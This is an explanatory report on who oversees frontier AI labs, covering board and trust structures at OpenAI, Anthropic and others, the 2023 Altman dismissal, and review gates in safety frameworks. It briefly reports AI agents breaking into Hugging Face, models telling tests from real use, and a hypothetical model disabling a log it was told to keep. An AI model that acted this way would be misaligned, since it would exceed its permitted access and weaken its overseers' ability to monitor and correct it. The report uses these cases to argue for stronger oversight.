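# Institutional oversight of AI development programmes: who checks a lab's leader, and how supervisors shape the research

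## What overseeing an AI programme involves

Oversight of an AI programme is scrutiny by people who do not run it but can question, delay or stop it. The most important programmes belong to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time). At each company, a lab leader, usually a chief executive or head of research, decides what the researchers train, how long they test it and when outsiders may use it. Directors, investors, regulators and outside assessors all have some claim to check those decisions. How much they can check depends partly on how far the work has progressed.

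### How a frontier model gets built

Training comes first and has two stages. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. In post-training, they adapt the model to its purpose, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers spend much of that before anyone knows exactly what the model can do.

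Testing overlaps with post-training, since developers alternate between the two until the results satisfy them. They give the model standard tasks and run red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs attack it to find weaknesses. Performance in tests does not reliably predict behaviour in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Developers can use a model internally well before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal versions with fewer safeguards than public ones and much wider permissions, sometimes including the ability to launch training runs. Harm can therefore begin before release. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with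 four firms* recounts how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

Releasing a model can mean giving a few chosen customers access, running an online service open to everyone, or publishing the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. A company can switch off a service but cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. Developers also keep updating a model after release, so the version that customers use in June may differ from the one that assessors tested in March.

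### Who can see what

| Who | What they usually see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Code, training logs, test transcripts, colleagues' private doubts | Object, report, resign |
| Lab leader | Anything on request, though mostly in summary | Set the schedule, share out computing resources, launch or hold |
| Board | Papers that managers prepare, and whatever else directors insist on | Dismiss the leader, set conditions, refuse approval |
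| Owners and investors | Accounts and briefings | Vote, where their shares carry votes; give or withhold money |
| Customers | The released product | Complain, sue, buy elsewhere |
| Regulators | What the law obliges the company to file | Demand information, impose penalties, in some places forbid |
| Outside assessors | What their contract allows | Report what they find |
| Press and public | Incidents, leaks, published documents | Embarrass, organise, vote |

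Directors can forbid a launch, but they rely on what the leader's staff write for them. The researchers who read the test transcripts lack that authority, though they do have informal power. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more people to use this power, argues that companies give way partly because they fear losing staff who decide they work for the villains (Wiblin, *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). Informal power can also protect a leader. In 2023, an employee revolt helped bring back OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, four days after the board dismissed him (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

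Boards vary widely in how well they have equipped themselves for oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on their safety frameworks, the published rules on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards and decisions. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, a unit inside the company that checks whether controls work and reports to the board. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could score well or badly regardless of how diligent its board is.

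Regulators and the public have the least information about a model while it is used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only by employees produces none of the user complaints, researchers' analyses and press coverage that a released product does. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug trials, where companies must submit protocols to the regulator before and during testing.

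Most outside assessors have had the same access as any ordinary user, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit embedded assessors from four organisations, who would work inside the lab for a time. Their access may include source code, training data and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro. One critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

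### Why the leader's own judgement falls short

The case for overseeing a lab's leader rests on the leader's position, so it applies even to a leader who is careful, honest and better informed than any critic.

The leader knows what data went into the model, what safety problems came up and how internal tests turned out, and outsiders mostly do not. The leader also gains from speed, since a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose business to a less cautious one. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They also raise the danger of groupthink, in which close-knit teams keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away.

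Oversight also has to consider who gets hurt. Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026) quotes this remark in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. The trade itself is defensible, and societies make a similar one with cars and medicines. But a public body reviews the trade for medicines before they are sold, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

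Economists call the general difficulty the principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose work the principal cannot fully observe. "Agent" here does not refer to an AI agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined the relationship as a contract under which principals engage someone to perform a service and delegate some decisions to that person. They divided its costs into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and the "residual loss" from decisions that still go against the principal's interest. They found the problem at every level of management, so a head of research faces it with a team leader much as a board does with a chief executive.

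In an invented example, a lab has a coding model ready to ship. The safety team estimates a 1 in 20 chance of a serious fault, which two more weeks of testing would reveal in time to fix. Waiting would cost $20 million in sales. Shipping the fault would cost the company $600 million, so shipping now carries an expected loss of $30 million, and the owners would rather wait. But the leader's bonus depends on beating a rival to market, and the board gets only one slide with the words "no blocking issues", so the model ships. This leaves the owners $10 million worse off on average, which is the residual loss. If the directors had sent a specialist to read the test logs, the fee would have counted as monitoring. A promise by the leader to forfeit the bonus if the fault surfaced would have been bonding.

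Now suppose the fault would cost the company only $100 million but would cost people outside it $1 billion. The company's expected loss drops to $5 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so a loyal, perfectly informed board acting for the owners would also ship. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $55 million. Better reporting from the leader to the board would not fix this, because the outsiders who would bear most of the loss are not parties to the contract. They need overseers who answer to somebody other than the owners, such as a regulator, a court, or perhaps directors whose legal duty extends beyond profit.

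There is some evidence that outside checking works. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers addressed before release. Labs can also benefit from being checked. Jensen and Meckling offered their theory to explain why managers voluntarily hire independent auditors, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to win over wary business customers and insurers.

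### Four conditions for working oversight

An overseer needs information about the work, the competence to understand it, independence from the people who run it, and the authority to impose consequences.

Suppose a lab wants to let a new model edit the company's code without a person approving each change. In 3 of 400 trial runs, the model switched off a log it had instructions to leave alone. The plan needs a review panel's approval.

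A panel without information sees only that the model "passed more than 99% of runs", which is true, and approves it. If the panel has all 400 transcripts but no member who can interpret them, the three runs look like ordinary bugs. Experts with the transcripts would spot the trouble at once, but they may well write "acceptable with monitoring" if the lab leader sets their pay and has already announced the date. A panel that lacks only authority can report the problem clearly, but the leader can still turn the model on.

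Overseers tend to lack one condition in particular, which varies from one overseer to another. Governments can compel and punish, but most struggle to hire and keep people with the technical knowledge, as Brundage and colleagues note. People with that knowledge have often worked for a lab or hope to, which is why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for anyone moving between industry and audit work, in either direction.

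The longest experience with independence and authority comes from social media. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write as members of the board that Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about users' posts. They ask for irrevocable funding, and for fixed terms during which the company can remove a member only for cause. Their board has issued more than 200 decisions, and its orders to leave up or take down content bind Meta. Its more than 300 recommendations are not binding, and by the board's own count Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part. That is a respectable rate for advice, but Meta chose which ones to adopt. Publication can make up for some of the missing authority, since a company that ignores a public warning will take the blame if the warning proves right.

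### What oversight costs

Checks take time, which delays any good a model would do as well as any harm. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits will always cost something, and that deeper audits cost more. If only the careful labs submit to audits, they fall behind the others. An overseer who understands less than the leader can also mistakenly stop something harmless. These are good reasons to hold every frontier lab to the same checks and to reserve the slowest checks for irreversible steps, such as publishing weights.

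Labs also have fair reasons for secrecy. They have trade secrets to protect, some details of how a model could help an attacker would themselves help an attacker, and every extra reader is another possible leak. These reasons seem weaker given that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their own systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. The board would then receive a full report, and everyone else a redacted one. An internal audit unit might carry less risk of leaks, but its staff depend on the company for their income. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats balancing security and independence as a question of how to staff the unit.

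Capture, in which overseers come to serve those they are supposed to check, is hard to prevent through institutional design and can happen without bribery. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, where the manufacturer certified too much of its own work, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI assessors depend on the labs' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies know the technology better than most officials do, but they would be writing the standards for their own conduct.

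False assurance is the most serious of these objections, because it can leave people worse off than no oversight. The public has long taken a clean financial audit as proof that there is no fraud, though auditors promise much less. The gap is probably wider with AI, because a red team that finds nothing may have had too little access, and companies frequently update their systems without inviting the assessors back. A hospital or a ministry that reads "independently assessed" may then drop its own precautions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and withdraw the finding automatically once those assumptions no longer hold.

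## Working out who can stop the project

Anyone setting up oversight of an AI programme should begin with the company's legal papers and bills, which are a better guide to who can stop the programme than an organisation chart. A chief executive may hold the votes that elect the directors above him, and the whole programme may run on machines rented from a cloud supplier that isn't on the chart.

### How to trace the power

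The first step is to find out who can dismiss the leader. A company's bylaws set out how many directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive and how much notice they must give. The next step is to find out who elects and removes those directors, then who chooses the electors, and so on until the chain reaches someone nobody else can remove or, in some cases, loops back to the leader.

The next step is to identify who can block a release. Many people are consulted before a launch, but a person can block it only if their refusal would keep the model unreleased even when the leader disagrees. It also matters which decisions they can block, since a right to stop a public launch doesn't prevent employees from continuing to use the model internally.

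A supplier or investor who could halt the work within a year by withdrawing has power over it, even without a vote. The lab's own commitments also matter, because a company that has promised to pay for computing it has not yet used will find a long delay expensive.

The final question is who can change the rules, because a safeguard offers little protection if a simple majority can delete it next month. The company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) sets the percentage of votes needed to amend it, and may require the consent of particular shareholders. Sometimes the company must also notify an official.

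An assessor should record the document behind each answer and the last time anyone used the power. A listed company has to publish most of these documents, but for a private one the assessor may have to piece together their contents from agreements with officials, court testimony and leaks.

Here are the answers for five labs as they stood in November 2026.

| Lab | Who appoints and dismisses the leader | Who can block a release | Who supplies money and computing | Who can change these rules |
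|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee; the company's board | Microsoft and other investors; several cloud suppliers | The Foundation, in major cases after notice to California's attorney general |
| Anthropic | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven members | The board | Public shareholders, Amazon, Google, chip makers | Shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of general votes; the trust has separate protection |
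| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive, under Alphabet's board | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet, largely from its own revenue and data centres | Alphabet's founders, through shares with extra votes |
| Meta | In law the board, in practice Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Meta, largely from advertising | Zuckerberg |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | In law SpaceX's board, in practice Elon Musk | Musk | SpaceX and its shareholders | Musk |

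Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai can overrule him on any release, but is also responsible for the revenue the release would bring in. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes, so other shareholders have little say.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. Since October 2025 it has consisted of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time.

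The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in this arrangement because they supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control altogether. Both officials agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for conditions, which OpenAI accepted in Delaware's review and in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The main ones are these:

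- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of stock, Class N. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give that stock up.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.
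- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in its Class N rights.
- The company must lend the Foundation whatever staff, models and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Notice is weaker than a veto. It gives the attorney general three weeks to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court.

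The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It reviews safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and the memorandum provides for a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives all board papers. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

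Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, as the Foundation has confirmed, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at OpenAI until 2021, and later evaluated frontier models for the American government. He seems independent of the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

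Christiano's arrival may also fulfil an overdue promise, depending on which state's wording applies. Both states wanted a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Delaware asked for at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano make two. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) in addition to Kolter. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, which Christiano was not. The difference matters because a long-serving director who gave up a company seat would know things about the company's affairs that a newcomer would not.

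The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that on many other occasions it had held a model up by asking for more data. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the dates and reasons remain secret. The testimony weakens an earlier criticism by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who in October 2025 called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

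Not For Private Gain's other complaints are better supported. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, though it has hired people to give away money. The Foundation's board could demand such staff under the California memorandum, so it is at least partly responsible if the committee has none. Neither OpenAI's definition of "safety and security" nor the 2024 resolution that describes the committee's authority is public. The group could not establish whether anybody told the committee about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

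The two boards also overlap heavily. The Foundation's announcements name eleven directors, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom it added to both boards in 2026. Nine of the eleven serve on both. Altman is one of the nine, so he helps choose the directors who can dismiss him. Vélez and Vince run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". California requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance officer helps provide.

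### Owning shares and choosing directors

When OpenAI completed its restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. By late 2026 the Foundation's stake had fallen to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. These stakes determine who gets the profits, but not who appoints the directors. Microsoft appoints none, despite its larger stake. The Foundation appoints all of them and could continue to do so if it sold most of its ordinary shares, because the right comes with its Class N shares.

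Ordinary shareholders have one way to interfere, which is to vote directors out. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Assuming one vote per share and a Foundation that opposed the removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to succeed in October 2025. With the Foundation's stake at 22.5%, they would need about 86%, and each new issue of shares to investors slightly reduces the percentage required. They still could not choose the replacements, but the threat of removal may be enough to make a director less cautious.

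The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI says this aligns the Foundation with long-term success. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it could lead the safety committee to favour speed, since the company earns nothing from a model it holds back.

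### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It splits control between a trust and its seven founders.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds one Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for them to elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. The trustees now elect four of seven, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared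 gains since* (2026) reports. This gives the trust's directors a majority of one, so management wins a vote if one of them sides with the other three.

The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they would have to work through the directors, replacing any who refused. No body outside the company has a published right, like that of OpenAI's committee, to hold back a model. The Anthropic board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's influence over a particular launch depends on how well its four directors understand the model and how willing they are to outvote the people who built it.

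The founders decide most other matters. Through a company called Founder LLC, they hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder business, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide how it is voted. The seven together own about 10% of the company, by the estimate in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so four founders with roughly 6% of the shares can outvote all other shareholders combined. The company warned investors that the founders will keep this voting power even if their economic stake shrinks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

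Amazon and Google are in almost the opposite position. Each holds a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic designed a class of stock for strategic partners that carries almost no votes. Their leverage comes instead from Anthropic's commitments to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could afford to hold a model back for some months. A delay of a year or two would be much harder to afford, even if the trustees wanted one.

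The lawyers' account from 2023 described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Before the flotation, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not judge the trust without knowing how large that majority had to be. The founders' new share makes the size of the majority more important. If the failsafe still exists and Class F votes count towards the total, the founders can veto any attempt to weaken the trust, and they already have more than half the votes needed to weaken it themselves. Before relying on the trust, an assessor should check the current charter for the required majority and whether Class F votes count towards it.

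Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. The Standard reports that once most have left and their special share has gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. This would slow down a hostile takeover, but also shareholders who wanted a more careful board.

### Boards under one person's control

A board can have a full set of committees and still be unable to restrain a controlling shareholder. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares with ten votes each, so he has a majority of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. The directors know this, so in a disagreement over an AI model they would normally advise him rather than overrule him.

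Musk has a similar hold on xAI, which SpaceX absorbed in 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* observes that SpaceX's public share sale that June concentrated power in Musk, and contrasts this with Anthropic, where seven people must form a majority. They have worked together for years and may not disagree often, but a member can still be outvoted.

Directors of a controlled company can still insist on seeing test results, put an objection in the minutes, or resign and explain why. They owe duties to the company, and other shareholders can sue if they neglect those duties. But the decisive pressure usually comes from outside. The Straits Times recounts that Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. An official who wants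 to influence Meta or xAI will probably get further with a legal power over the company than by persuading its independent directors.

A reasonable argument for concentrated control is that a founder with secure votes can hold back a profitable model without fear that investors will remove him. Anthropic justifies its own arrangement along these lines, calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But the argument holds only while the founder's judgement is good, and concentrated control provides no remedy once it isn't.

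### Five days at OpenAI

The best-known attempt to use formal power over a lab leader took place at OpenAI between 17 and 22 November 2023. At the time, the nonprofit's board controlled the whole enterprise, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Its members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. Four votes were enough because three other directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced. With those three still on the board, a majority would have needed five.

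On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the board dismissed Altman on a video call. It said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and ran OpenAI's models on its cloud service, got very little notice. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours. An internal memo told staff that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance", but gave them no specific reason for it.

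By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors discussed bringing him back and agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors had been looking for someone else to run the company. Two technology executives reportedly turned them down, and Dario Amodei declined to discuss a deal that might have merged OpenAI with Anthropic. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, to run OpenAI.

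On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. The threat was credible because Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at the company, which gave the staff a leader to follow and an employer able to pay them.

On Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, who became chairman. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman and Brockman gave up their seats as part of the compromise. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct. He was chief executive again on Wednesday 22 November.

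The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. Announcing the result in March 2024, the new board said that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month. According to a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, the firm produced no written report for release, though many employees had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this.

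Toner gave the removed directors' side in May 2024. She alleged that Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said two executives had described "psychological abuse" to the board and supplied documents. On this reading, the directors acted because they could no longer rely on what Altman told them, and the staff letter partly reflected fear of retaliation. The New Yorker later reported that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and other material at the board's request, alleging a pattern of lying.

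The directors who replaced them attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and the chief executive. In their summary of the WilmerHale review, they said it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. That contradicts the popular theory that the board had discovered a dangerous model. It does less to rebut Toner, because a board that depends on its chief executive for information has an oversight problem once it stops believing him, even if every product is safe. Since the new directors published only a summary, outsiders cannot tell how the investigators weighed her specific allegations.

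The courts have not settled who can stop the project either. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company and Altman and later sought to reverse the 2025 restructuring. He lost in May 2026, when the jury concluded that he had sued too late. The most useful evidence from the trial was Kolter's testimony, which showed that the new structure had delayed a model without a fight over who ran the company, something the old board never managed.

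### Signs that a power cannot be used

The 2023 directors had enough votes and followed the bylaws, but people with no vote on the board reversed their decision in less than a week. Several of the weaknesses were visible beforehand, and an assessor can look for them at any lab.

OpenAI's board had no successor ready when it dismissed Altman. Its first choice as interim leader soon wanted him back, and it was still approaching candidates two days later. A director who says the board could replace the leader should be able to name someone who has already agreed to take over immediately. It also helps to have somebody who can explain the decision to staff. OpenAI's directors had a lot of evidence but told employees almost nothing, so most of what employees heard that weekend came from Altman's supporters.

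Another warning sign is a board whose advisers all work for the leader. Directors need their own lawyer before they consider dismissing the leader, and their own technical adviser before they refuse a release. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has separate counsel. Without it, directors who want to overrule the company may have to rely on the company's lawyers for advice.

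A power that nobody has ever used should also arouse suspicion. The leader may already behave as the overseers wish, but the overseers may equally have decided that using the power would do too much damage. Small uses are reassuring, because a committee that has formally requested a delay twice without resistance will find it easier to do so again. If a board can only dismiss the leader, it has to risk the whole company to act on any disagreement.

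An assessor should also ask how much money the people whose cooperation the board needs would lose if the leader were removed. In November 2023 OpenAI's investors were preparing to buy shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Sam Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. Many employees surely had other reasons for wanting Altman back, but employees also held shares, which gave them a large financial stake in his return.

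Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured anxious investors and clients that weekend that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The trust's legal position is stronger than that of OpenAI's old board in one respect, because it can keep replacing directors until it finds some who agree with it. But thousands of current and former Anthropic employees are now millionaires on paper, and most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the flotation to sell the bulk of their shares. If the trustees concluded in early 2027 that Amodei had to go, they would be asking for the staff's support while staff could see the share price fall but could not sell most of their shares.

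## Setting the points at which work must be reviewed

A review gate is a point at which work may not continue until a named person or body has approved it. Review gates give a board a milder option than dismissing the lab's leader, because an overseer can hold up a single training run or launch.

Developers describe their review points in safety frameworks. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, compared twelve of these frameworks in December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for halting a release, so an overseer could not cite their frameworks to stop a training run.

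### Where the gates can go

The earliest review comes before a large training run, when the lab has not yet spent most of the money and no dangerous model exists. Reviewers can catch badly secured computers, or a schedule with no time for testing, while these are still easy to fix. A later review could find the same faults, but by then a thief might have copied the model's weights, and managers would be reluctant to abandon a finished model. However, reviewers at this early stage have no model to test and must rely on forecasts.

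A required review partway through a training run lets developers test the unfinished model and stop if it has become dangerous sooner than they expected. It can also catch harm caused by the training itself. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and those actions may include running code or using the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which models used such tools.

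The next review point comes before internal use, when employees first let the model work on the company's own systems. A release review doesn't cover models that the company has no plans to release. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

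Outside testing needs its own approval because the model is then under somebody else's control. Reviewers can check how well the testers would contain it and make sure that testing starts early enough for the results to change the launch date.

The review before release should cover questions that depend on customers, such as how strangers might misuse the model and who should get its most dangerous abilities. It is also the last chance to keep the weights private. Large changes after launch, such as letting customers retrain the model, need another review.

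If an overseer can add only one review point, the best place for it is probably before internal use, since harm can begin at that stage and most frameworks already address release.

### What to settle in advance

People will argue about a review point when it is about to cost them money, so its rules need to be written down well before then.

The trigger for a review can be an amount of computing, a date, a test result or a change in what the model is allowed to access. Dates and amounts of computing are hard to dispute but are weak indicators of danger. Test results are more relevant, but somebody has to interpret them. It therefore makes sense to combine triggers. Naver's framework, for instance, calls for an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. For agents, new permissions should also trigger a review, because the same model is more dangerous once it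 can act without approval.

The rules on evidence should cover how hard testers must try and what counts as a pass. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks testers to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, using its strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses. It treats even that result as a lower bound. Pass marks for safeguards are much rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored no developer above 10% for stating measurable ones, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but without a pass mark outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% was good enough or just the best OpenAI could achieve.

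It is easier to hold someone responsible when one person makes the decision, but a committee is harder to pressure. Naver gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, but most developers give it to executives. An assessor should ask who can overturn a refusal and who can overturn an approval. If the lab leader can overturn a refusal, the review is only advisory, though requiring the leader to give written reasons would still make overruling it uncomfortable.

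The last choice is what happens if nobody decides. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules from August 2026, for example, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default favours safety, but it will stop some harmless work. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

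### How a finding moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" opens up a new route with no ready precedent. Under the version of April 2025, a finding moves through the company like this:

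1. Testers run automated evaluations, each with a score fixed beforehand as a warning sign, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a "deep dive" first, such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
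4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests changes.
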